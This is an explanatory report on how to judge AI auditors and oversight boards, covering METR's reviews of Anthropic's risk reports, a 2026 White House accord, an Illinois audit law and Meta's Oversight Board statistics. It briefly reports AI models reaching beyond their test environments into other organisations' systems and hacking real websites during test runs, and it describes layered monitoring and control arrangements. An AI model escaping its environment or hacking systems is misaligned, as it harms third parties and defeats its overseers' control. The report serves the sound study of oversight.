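# Measuring the effectiveness of AI auditors and oversight boards beyond accepted recommendations

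## What do AI auditors and oversight boards do, and what would make them effective?

AI auditors and oversight boards examine AI companies, or the systems those companies build, and report what they find. An AI auditor is a person or organisation, independent of a system's developers, that examines the system or the company against stated claims or standards. An oversight board is a standing body that a company or an authority sets up to review decisions and give rulings or advice. The organisation under examination is called the auditee.

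AI auditors and oversight boards exist because outsiders can see little of how an AI company works. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that openness alone will not solve this, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose that independent experts inspect the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Financial auditing works in much the same way and has the same difficulty, which is that people must judge how good an auditor is without seeing what the auditor saw.

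The usual measure of an AI auditor or oversight board is the number of its recommendations the company accepts. That number is easy to collect, but a company can accept advice and never carry it out, or accept advice it had already decided to follow. An auditor or board is effective when its work improves what it was set up to improve, and showing this takes other kinds of evidence.

### Four kinds of body

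Outside auditors work from the material a company gives them. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to demand redactions, meaning the removal of information before publication. It used neither right, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR has no power to make Anthropic act on its findings. It takes no payment from AI companies, except that it gets some of the computing power it uses on their products for free, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR has disclosed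 that this benefit and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a company, with access to its internal systems, documents or staff. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees had taken up this role at Anthropic, with office space and access close to that of the company's own risk assessors. They can publish findings without the company's approval, subject to narrow redactions, but they cannot require the company to act on them. Anthropic also has an embedding agreement with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR pointed out that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools in other firms, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible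 conflict of interest.

Some companies create boards that publish rulings. The best known is Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust. The board decides appeals about posts on Meta's platforms, using case files and Meta's answers to its questions. Its ruling on a single post binds Meta, but its policy advice does not.

Internal committees are part of a company's own governance, and the company pays for them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee of directors that hears management's briefings on safety tests and can delay the release of a model, though it meets in private. Oversight bodies therefore tend not to have both power and openness. METR can tell the public a good deal but can't compel a company to act. OpenAI's committee can stop a product, but outsiders may not know that it considered doing so. Meta's board can both inform the public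 and compel action, but only over individual posts. The records available for evaluating these bodies therefore differ in each case.

### From examination to outcome

An auditor or board produces most of its effects through a series of steps. It examines something and reaches a finding, the auditee responds, someone changes a practice, and the change affects users or the public.

In a hypothetical case, a company says its chatbot refuses to help people make dangerous pathogens. An auditor tests the claim and finds that the refusals fail when the request is in Finnish. The company accepts the finding and says it will extend its filter to other languages. Its engineers do so on the public website but forget the version that other businesses build into their products, so anyone who wants the information can get it there. The auditor tested the claim well, found a real flaw and got the company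 to agree to fix it. In a tally of accepted recommendations, the audit would count as a complete success, even though the company only partly changed its practice and the public is no safer.

Several terms keep these stages apart:

- *Uptake* is the auditee's statement that it accepts a recommendation. In the example, it is the company's announcement.
- *Verified implementation* is a change that someone other than the auditee has confirmed from evidence, for instance by repeating the Finnish requests on both versions of the chatbot.
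- An *outcome* is the effect on users or the public, such as fewer errors or less harm.
- *Influence* is a difference in what the auditee or others do, decide or discuss that would not have occurred without the body.
- The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the audit or the board.

Influence is the hardest of these to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the auditor. If the engineers had already scheduled the Finnish filter for that month, the auditor would have had no influence on it, even if an outsider could verify every line of the new code. An auditor can also have influence when a company publicly rejects its recommendation, for example if a legislator reads the same report and writes the recommendation into a bill.

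Losses add up along the chain. Suppose a system has 100 faults. The auditor finds 50 of them, the company accepts 45 of the findings, engineers complete 30 of the promised changes, and 15 of those changes remove the harm. The company can truthfully report that it accepted 90 per cent of the findings, although 85 of the 100 faults do as much damage as before. If the company would have fixed 5 of the other 15 without an audit, the auditor is responsible for 10 of the repairs.

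Audits often start to lose effectiveness at the examination stage. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release but received four, according to a disclosure that NPR describes. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. When an auditor in that position reports no serious fault, readers cannot easily tell whether the model is safe or the auditor had too little time to find a fault.

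Much of the writing on AI auditing concerns what makes an audit credible. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest the auditor can rule out having been deceived by the company about anything material. They place the best current practice at the first level and judge the top two not yet feasible. The levels help readers decide how much to trust an audit's findings, but they do not measure its effectiveness, because a company can ignore a credible audit.

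METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that AI systems might automate AI research, then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. Anyone can compare the two reviews and follow the exchange between METR and Anthropic. But the comparison cannot establish whether Anthropic's staff then handled the model any differently, because a company can revise its description of a risk without changing its practices.

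Some effects bypass part of the chain. An anticipatory effect is a change made because scrutiny is coming, before any finding or recommendation. For example, a company that expects an auditor may repair a fault before the auditor arrives, and the repair will not appear in any list of findings.

### Different aims, different measures

Some auditors and oversight boards exist mainly to correct faults, and the natural measure of their effectiveness is how many faults disappear. In testing before a model's release, for example, evaluators probe the model, developers fix the faults this reveals, and the evaluators test again.

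Other work aims to inform the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and interviews with staff to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its main finding was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Such a study should be judged by whether readers now hold more accurate beliefs, and what evidence supports those beliefs, rather than by the number of recommendations accepted. By that standard the result was mixed, because METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and conceded that the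 redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

METR published a companion piece the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The disagreement is useful to readers who would otherwise have only Anthropic's account, even if Anthropic never revises that account.

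Counting accepted recommendations is a poor way to measure deterrence. When the prospect of an audit keeps a company honest, the auditor has little to recommend, so a very successful auditor and a negligent one can leave similar records. Redress, meaning a remedy for a person whom a decision has wronged, needs a different measure. An appeal has served its purpose when a user gets a wrongly deleted post back, whether or not the company changes the rule behind the deletion. A fair evaluation has to start from the body's purpose and use several measures if the body has several purposes.

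### The accord and the Illinois law of 2026

These distinctions began to matter in practice in 2026, when outside auditing became part of federal policy and state law in the United States. On 29 September President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

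*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), in The Western Journal, quotes an accord that describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess the same thing. A committee of independent directors then receives all the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The external auditor is therefore responsible for finding problems, and the company's own board for getting them fixed. The accord does not specify whether the auditor should return to confirm the fixes, which would verify that accepted recommendations had been implemented.

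The accord is also voluntary. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that it has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". She still sees it as a shift, because officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do such reviews, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that the accord does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

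Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI models when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer sets out how it manages catastrophic risks.

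The developer pays the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report with appropriate redactions. It must also describe the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as confidentiality allows.

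The Act requires the auditor to describe material deviations and any recommendations, but it does not require the developer to follow the recommendations. However, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, so an auditor who documents a breach may give the state's attorney general initial evidence for a case. The developer writes the framework. The Act prescribes the topics it must cover but lets the developer define its own risk thresholds, so an audit can find full compliance with a framework that requires little.

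Industry critics objected from the opposite side. A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that the law would have private firms make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, as CBS News reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work. His reply addressed the supply of auditors but not the lack of agreed standards. The Act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but evaluators told NPR that frontier AI has no common standards yet for how they work with the companies or what their reports must include.

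## What does counting accepted recommendations show, and what does it hide?

Meta's Oversight Board is a useful test of counting accepted recommendations, because both the Board and Meta publish what happened to the Board's recommendations. Meta may refuse a recommendation, but it must respond to each one publicly within 60 days. It had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

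### How the Board came to check Meta's answers

In its first year, the Board recorded only whether Meta agreed to a recommendation. *Burden of Proof* (Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Board could not tell how far Meta had carried out a recommendation or whether Meta had misread it, and had not settled what would count as proof. In one early case, the Board asked for a report on how Meta had enforced its content rules in general during the COVID-19 pandemic. Meta replied that it would look for ways to show how well it was fighting COVID-19 misinformation, a narrower subject. A tally of agreements could easily have recorded this as a success.

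In July 2021 the Board created an Implementation Committee and hired a team to support it. Since then the team has judged Meta's response to a recommendation separately from what Meta then does.

The staff check whether each response addresses every part of the recommendation, gives a concrete timeline and commits to concrete action. A response that does all three is rated "comprehensive", one that does two is "somewhat comprehensive", and any other is "not comprehensive". The staff rate Meta again whenever it provides an update, and they count what it said before, so Meta can improve a poor rating by filling the gaps. Of Meta's first responses, 53 per cent were rated "somewhat comprehensive" because they had no timeline. Shiffman and colleagues explain that a single recommendation may involve many Meta teams, which cannot quickly agree on dates.

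The rating mixes clarity with agreement. If Meta addressed every point of a recommendation and explained in detail why it was refusing, it would pass only one of the three tests and get the same rating as if it had ignored the recommendation. The tests detect vague promises well, but they give little indication of whether Meta took the Board's argument seriously.

The staff sort implementation into seven categories, which the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* still lists. The most important factor is whether Meta has supplied evidence, such as a published rule, a screenshot of a new notice to users or internal data. Shiffman and colleagues report the status of the recommendations on 11 December 2023, when the Board had issued 242. A recommendation is "closed" once Meta has either finished with it or declined it and no longer reports on it.

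| Status in December 2023 | Share of all issued | Share of closed |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented in full, with proof | 17% | 26% |
| Implemented in part, with proof | 10% | 15% |
| In progress | 33% | – |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without proof | 19% | 29% |
| Declined after Meta studied feasibility | 5% | 7% |
| Declined, ignored or reframed | 15% | 23% |
| Awaiting a first response | 1% | – |

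"In part" means Meta carried out a central component of the recommendation but left out something important or did it somewhat differently. "Reframed" means Meta changed the request so much that its work would no longer achieve what the Board wanted.

### One record, four success rates

The first two rows of the table add up to 27 per cent of all 242 recommendations, or about 65. The Board could confirm that Meta had implemented these at least in part, so 27 per cent is the closest figure to verified implementation. Dividing the same 65 by the roughly 160 closed recommendations gives a success rate of 41 per cent. If we count all 242 and accept Meta's word where it gave no proof, the rate is 46 per cent. Adding the recommendations in progress brings it to 79 per cent.

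The 27 per cent figure is unfair to Meta in one respect, because it counts a recommendation made the previous month as a failure. It may also be too low, because Meta sometimes made a change without proving it. This seems to have happened with a protest slogan in Iran, where the Board found signs of the change in public data. Counting only closed recommendations avoids penalising Meta for recent ones, but it also leaves out the slow and difficult ones. Nearly half of the recommendations in progress concerned how Meta enforces its rules, and these almost always take longer than changes to the rules themselves. The 46 per cent figure depends on trusting Meta, the company being audited. The 79 per cent figure is hard to defend as a success rate because it counts a plan the same as a finished change, though it does show how often Meta had at least not refused.

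The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) has a later version of the table, correct to 18 August 2025, when the Board had made 317 recommendations. Meta had demonstrably implemented 60 in full and 47 in part. Another 89 were in progress, and Meta had reported 47 as done, or as existing practice, without publishing proof. It had declined 46, including 12 after a feasibility study, and had omitted or reframed 26. The same four calculations give these results:

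| What counts as success | December 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proven, as a share of all issued | 27% | 34% |
| Proven, as a share of closed | 41% | 47% |
| Proven or reported without proof, as a share of all issued | 46% | 49% |
| Proven, reported without proof or in progress, as a share of all issued | 79% | 77% |

The strictest rate rose by seven percentage points while the loosest fell by two, so a reader could conclude from the same record that Meta was becoming more responsive or less. The strict rate deserves more weight because it rose as a result of Meta completing more changes and supplying evidence for them. But most of that evidence comes from Meta, and the Board can rarely collect its own.

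### What the reported 75 per cent counts

In December 2025, the Oversight Board said in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the Board's more than 300 recommendations, but gave no breakdown. The trade publication Social Media Today repeated the figure as a sign of the Board's value.

The Board cannot have verified nearly that many. Seventy-five per cent of 317 is 238, and in August it had proof for 107. It would have had to confirm another 131 in less than four months, although it had added only 32 since its previous annual report. Even if it had counted everything Meta said it had finished or was already doing, the August total would have been only 154.

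The likely explanation is in the annual report, where the Board gave a figure of 74 per cent and defined it as recommendations that are implemented, in progress or, by Meta's account, "work it already does". The 75 per cent almost certainly covers the same three groups, but this time the Board called all of them "implemented". The rows of the August table come to 77 per cent, and the Board does not explain the difference. In the report's foreword, the co-chairs stress that their method requires Meta to prove implementation. That is true of the first two rows of the table, but the headline figure also includes 47 recommendations for which Meta had published no proof and 89 that it had not finished.

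The Oversight Board's home page, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world*, gave a third figure. In September 2026 it still listed 60 per cent of more than 250 recommendations as "implemented or in progress". This figure is probably old and leaves out the claims without proof, since the proven recommendations and those in progress add up to exactly 60 per cent in the December 2023 table. Anyone who compared the home page with the five-year report would think that Meta had improved by 15 points, but on the home page's apparent definition the rate in August 2025 was 62 per cent.

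Meta calculates its own rate in yet another way. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 per cent of the 326 recommendations. The figure was 81 per cent of 309 in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, and 75 per cent in the autumn of 2022, when Meta (2022) used almost the same wording. Exploring feasibility commits the company to very little, because it may still decide against the change. Meta's 75 per cent in 2022 therefore measures something different from the Board's 75 per cent in 2025.

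On its *Oversight Board recommendations* page, Meta calls a recommendation "complete" when it has done what it promised in its response. If Meta promised less than the Board asked for, it can complete the recommendation without doing everything the Board asked.

### The Wampum Belt case

Shiffman and colleagues describe a recommendation that shows how this happens in practice. In 2021 a user posted a picture of Indigenous art that referred to the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in British Columbia. Meta's automated system flagged the post as possible hate speech, and a human moderator agreed. The Board found that the post was clearly speech against hatred, which Meta's own rules protected.

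To learn how often Meta made this mistake, the Board recommended that Meta test how accurately it applied the exceptions to its hate speech rule for art and for speech about human rights violations. It also wanted Meta to examine whether moderators from the same region as such a post judged it better, and to share the results.

Meta replied that it would have to assess whether this was feasible. It had no separate category for art or for speech about human rights violations, and no ready sample of posts that fell under the exceptions. Its automated systems do not label posts that break no rule, so experts would have had to find and label enough of them by hand to give a meaningful result.

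Thirteen months after the recommendation, Meta gave the Board a figure for the precision of its hate speech enforcement as a whole, and described it as "consistently very high". Precision is the share of posts identified as hate speech that really are hate speech. Meta can't answer the Board's question with an overall figure. Suppose Meta removes a million posts as hate speech and is right about 950,000 of them, a precision of 95 per cent. If 500 of the removed posts were Indigenous art and Meta was wrong about every one, its precision would still be 95 per cent, because those 500 would be among the 50,000 mistakes.

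Shiffman and colleagues concede that Meta's figure addressed the spirit of the recommendation at a high level, but conclude that it gave no information about the original concern. They believe Meta was unwilling to divert resources from higher-priority work to help a small community. Meta may have been right that the study would be expensive, but that was a reason to decline the request openly. Giving a general accuracy figure instead made the refusal harder to see.

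An answer like this is also hard to classify. One reader might call it partial implementation, because Meta did assess its accuracy, while another might call it reframing, because Meta assessed something else. Calling it partial implementation produces a higher success rate than calling it reframing, but readers who see only the percentage won't know that it depends on this choice.

### What a careful count still leaves out

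Even if the Board had perfect evidence and never misclassified an answer, its success rate would be a poor measure of its influence, partly because every recommendation counts the same. In 2024 the Board advised Meta to relax its treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other single word. That recommendation counts no more than one from a recent case about animal sales, which asked Meta to reword its rule on trade in non-endangered animals between private users. Subjects that divide easily into parts also get more weight, because they can produce more recommendations. A single opinion, on the extra review that Meta gave to posts by prominent users, produced 32, about a tenth of all those issued by August 2025.

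The count also includes work Meta was already doing. In May 2026, for example, Meta answered "Work Meta Already Does" to a recommendation about finding dangerous misinformation quickly during crises. If that is accurate, the recommendation had no influence, but the Board still counts such answers in its headline rate. It lists them in the same table row as changes that Meta reported without offering proof, so outsiders cannot subtract them.

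The count also misses some of the Board's influence. When the Board selects a case, Meta sometimes looks at the post again and reverses its own decision. The Board then publishes a summary decision, a category that the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains. In 2024, 31 of its 65 decisions were of this kind. Meta might have corrected a few of the mistakes without the Board, but the timing suggests that selection alone often prompted the second look. These reversals helped the people involved without requiring Meta to accept any recommendation. The Board also believes that a recommendation Meta declines can lead to change later by drawing attention to a problem. That is plausible, but the Board gives no count of such cases.

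A company can also accept many small recommendations while making a large change in the other direction. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States. In April the Board said that Meta had decided "hastily", Dawn reported. *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (The Star, 2025) reports that the Board asked Meta to assess the replacement, Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, and to publish results every six months. In its item-by-item record for the second half of 2025, Meta was still "assessing feasibility" of a comparison between Community Notes and fact-checking. That answer counts as a success in Meta's 80 per cent. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a campaign group in Brussels, told reporters that moderation on Meta's platforms had "rather gotten worse" since the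 Board began. Penfrat is a critic, and the Board can't be blamed for everything Meta does, but a success rate for recommendations can't show whether he is right.

A recommendation also usually stays in the "implemented" column when the problem comes back. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta for a framework to measure how well it protected elections, including public reporting. Meta announced in June 2025 that it had created one. The Board listed this among its achievements in its five-year report, but admitted that it had not yet seen the framework in use. In October 2026, after further trouble in a Brazilian election, the Oversight Board (2026) issued a critical statement. An article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes' no controle* (2026), quotes the Board's complaint that Meta cites the number of accounts it removes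 but still publishes nothing that shows whether its election work is effective.

Sometimes the Board does not know whether an earlier change is still in place. At the Board's suggestion, Meta began warning some users before they published posts that might break the rules. Meta reported in October 2023 that it had warned users about more than 100 million pieces of content in 12 weeks, and that users deleted their posts more than 20 per cent of the time. In a later recommendation, which Meta answered in February 2026, the Board asked for a comparable feature in case the earlier one was "no longer in effect".

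### The incentive to ask for little

A success rate can also change what a board recommends, because the easiest way to raise it is to ask for things the company will readily accept and can easily prove it has done. Of the recommendations with proof of full or partial implementation in December 2023, 51 per cent concerned the wording of Meta's rules, 29 per cent enforcement and 20 per cent transparency. These shares partly reflect how often the Board made each type of request, but Shiffman and colleagues also found that recommendations about rules and transparency met the standard of proof most often. To carry these out, Meta usually has to publish something anyone can read. To prove that its moderators now make fewer mistakes, it would have to share internal data.

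A board that asks for ten changes of wording and gets nine has a success rate of 90 per cent. If it asks for ten changes to how moderators and automated systems work and gets four, its rate is 40 per cent, even though those four may help far more people. Both the company and the board would look better with the first list, because the company could say it listens and the board could say it has influence. Meta's Oversight Board also judges its own success on this measure, because it writes the recommendations and then decides whether Meta has followed them.

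The Board shows little sign of having given in to this temptation. It still makes requests that Meta is likely to resist. In May 2026, Meta refused outright to create a separate set of rules for AI-generated content, which made the Board's record slightly worse than if it had not asked. The temptation may be stronger for the commercial auditors that AI developers hire under the Illinois law, since they may worry that a developer will hire someone else next time if they make difficult recommendations.

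### Why the count is still worth keeping

Counting accepted recommendations takes little extra work, because the Board and Meta already produce most of the necessary documents. The count is also public, so outsiders can recalculate the rate and discover that "implemented" includes work in progress. Few other measures of oversight can be checked this way. If the categories stay the same, the figures for each category can be compared over time, even when the headline rates cannot.

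The main advantage of tracking recommendations is that it obliges Meta to state within 60 days what it will do and then to report on the recommendations that remain open. This produces refusals that critics, journalists and legislators can quote, and a record of promises that Meta might prefer to forget. Shiffman and colleagues report that responses in the lowest category became less common over time, which they credit partly to the ratings and partly to conversations in which the Board explained what it meant. They work from the Board's side and could not test what Meta would have done without the ratings, but their explanation is reasonable, since Meta could see exactly what was missing.

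The count of accepted recommendations is most informative when it is very low or falls sharply. If Meta stopped answering the Oversight Board or refused nearly all its recommendations, the count would show it at once. A high acceptance rate is much harder to interpret, because it could mean that the board is persuasive, that the board is timid, or that the company had already planned the changes.

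### Repairs that help

The most useful fix is to state in each recommendation what would count as implementing it. The Board began doing this after early misunderstandings with Meta. Stated criteria let readers check Meta's claims of compliance, as its record for the second half of 2025 shows. The Board had asked Meta to give researchers quick access to its Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, an older tool for studying public posts. The Board would consider the recommendation implemented when Meta supplied a list of the researchers who had used CrowdTangle and showed that at least 75 per cent of them had got access within three weeks. Meta launched a new application portal and marked the recommendation "complete", but it declined to share the list on privacy grounds, so it did not meet the Board's criterion.

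A companion recommendation asked for a survey in which at least 75 per cent of researchers said they could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. Meta pointed to its conversations with users and a public log of improvements, and also marked this recommendation "complete", classing it as a partial implementation. Meta may well have improved the tool, but because the Board had stated its measures in advance, any reader can see that Meta did not meet them. Without those measures, the dispute would have been about whether a better tool was good enough.

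However, a stated measure has to track the outcome the recommendation is meant to improve. In a 2025 recommendation, the Board asked Meta to let moderators see every image in a post before judging it, and said it would accept as proof internal documents describing the new interface. Those documents could confirm that the interface had changed, but not that moderators were making fewer mistakes.

The Board also now tries to put only one request in each recommendation, so that Meta can't answer the easy half and claim credit for the whole. This makes each item easier to check but the total less meaningful, because a complicated subject produces more items. Publishing the full table beside every headline rate would deal with much of that problem, as would separating recommendations by type and giving "already does" responses their own row. A later check on finished items would catch changes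 Meta has since withdrawn.

Even with these repairs, the Board would not know whether users were better off. Shiffman and colleagues distinguish data on implementation, which show whether Meta did what it promised, from data on impact, such as error rates or how often users break the rules again. Impact data are scarce. In October 2025, when the Board had made more than 300 recommendations, Meta listed completed impact assessments for twelve cases. Some of these give a number without context. In a case about breast cancer posts, for instance, Meta reported how many posts it had sent to a human reviewer instead of removing them automatically, but not how many it had removed altogether.

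## Which changes in a company's procedures are signs of influence?

A company that accepts an auditor's criticism still has to change how its staff work before anyone benefits. Changes in procedure can be observed long before there are data on harm, and they can follow a finding that came with no formal recommendation. They suggest influence but don't prove it, because companies revise their procedures for many reasons.

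### Signs and the records they leave

Identifying each sign requires records from before and after the audit. For example, an evaluator needs to see a survey's old questions to tell whether the company has improved it.

| Sign | Record to look for | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A redesigned test or staff survey | Old and new questions, answer options and sample | The old test had become too easy |
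| A rewritten safety argument | Dated versions and a list of the changes | New wording for the same reasoning |
| A delayed or narrowed release | The original plan and the reason for departing from it | Technical or commercial trouble |
| A new control or post | Start date, coverage, authority and results | An incident or a new legal duty |
| Faster repair of faults | Dates of the report, the repair and the retest | Easier faults |
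| A fault that does not return | The same test at the next audit | A narrower audit |

A delayed or cancelled release is easy to see but hard to interpret. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August 2026 Anthropic had no plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its Mythos models. The blogger thezvi suggested in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic might have specialised the model for internal work, might think it too dangerous, or might fear that it would speed up other developers. An auditor could claim the decision as a success only if Anthropic had once planned a release and some record linked the change of plan to the auditor's work.

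New controls raise the same difficulty. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. As thezvi points out, it began that review only after events at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company then built new monitoring and kept some high-risk training environments paused until staff could review them by hand. These changes are substantial, but trouble at a competitor prompted them. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. If an auditor had, the new monitoring would show that the warning was sound but had not led the company to act in time.

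A measure of how quickly a company repairs faults should run from when the auditor reports a fault to when someone retests the system, and it should include faults that are still open. If a company repairs eight of ten faults within a week and leaves the two hardest open for a year, the average for completed repairs is seven days at most and omits those two.

A retest also has to go beyond the auditor's examples. If a chatbot gave dangerous answers in Finnish, engineers may have blocked only the exact requests in the auditor's report. The next auditor should repeat those requests, then try new ones in Finnish and some in Estonian.

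### METR's two reviews of one argument

The best public before-and-after record of an AI audit concerns one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). In it, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Several of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to settle the question for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The model scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks. Anthropic had set 0.6 as the score below which it could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher.

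Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether Claude Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the tools around it. It reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR found that five of the 16 respondents had at first chosen something other than "unlikely". Anthropic sent them follow-up questions and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person with the rest.

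*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) updates METR's earlier review of the section as it stood on 27 April. The updated version assumes the revisions METR expected Anthropic to make, and it lists what METR removed. A "significant" issue introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion.

| METR's objection | Severity | After the expected revisions |
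|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Dropped |
| Anthropic left out that the survey asked only about "modest" improvements to tools | Minor | Dropped |
| The lowest answer option covered everything from 0 to 50 per cent | Significant | Kept |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their own work | Significant | Kept |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant | Kept |
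| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would show the danger before other fields | Significant | Kept |
| Follow-up messages could push staff towards low-risk answers | Minor | Kept |
| The survey's title and wording could do the same | Minor | Kept |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Kept |

METR dropped two objections after Anthropic changed a few words in its description of the survey. Seven objections remained, about how Anthropic had run the survey and what it inferred from the answers. These mattered more because employees had to tick the same box whether they put the chance at 2 per cent or 49 per cent, so even 16 clear answers could not have established that the risk was very low.

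The correction of the missing answer is nevertheless good evidence of a small influence, because METR's review is its most likely cause. METR learned of the problem from private correspondence, so no outside critic could have asked for the correction. Anthropic had also left its original summary unchanged since February, and METR describes the expected revisions as a response to its review.

Readers cannot confirm from the two reviews that Anthropic made the correction, because METR still only expected the public report to change when it published them on 8 May. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March, so any error on that list had stood for 44 days. Anthropic can make corrections faster. It published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the changelog dates a batch of corrections to 11 June. Most were small, such as fixing a wrong model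 name on some charts, but a dated changelog lets any reader confirm that a company has made a correction.

The reviews may also understate METR's influence. METR's staff had been discussing the evidence with Anthropic in a shared Slack channel since 6 March, and they showed the company a draft on 14 April. Any objection that Anthropic settled during those weeks would appear in neither version.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this, and it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own testing of the model and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report about sabotage by the same model, also in two versions. It again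 accepted the company's conclusion, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident.

The objections matter even though Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, because months of safe public use can reassure an auditor about a model already on sale, but not about an unreleased model or one like Model 2 that stays inside the company. In those cases the argument has to rely much more on the staff survey, and METR had shown that the survey was not strong enough for that.

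### What Anthropic changed later in 2026

Anthropic's next staff survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model announced in April. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a reader's summary of Anthropic's document on the model, 18 people took part and one thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. METR had advised a larger sample, but this survey had only two more participants than the previous one, which hardly meets that advice.

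The same document included an estimate that the model made staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that it was unclear what Anthropic meant by this. METR had made a related criticism, having found in its own experiments that people are poor judges of AI's effect on their work. But METR sent its list of disagreements only on 25 March, when the survey may already have been under way, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic had ignored the advice.

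The August risk report is a better test because Anthropic had had months to respond. thezvi's detailed reading of it describes three changes that match METR's objections.

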